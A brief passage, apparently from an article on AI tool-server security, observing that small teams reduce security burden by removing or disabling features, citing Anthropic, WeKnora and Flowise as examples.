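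Small teams can avoid some security work by removing or disabling features, as Anthropic did when it removed `git_init` and WeKnora did when it turned off STDIO servers. Users lose a feature, but the maintainers no longer have to anticipate every way to misuse it, which Flowise's developers tried to do with their list of approved commands.
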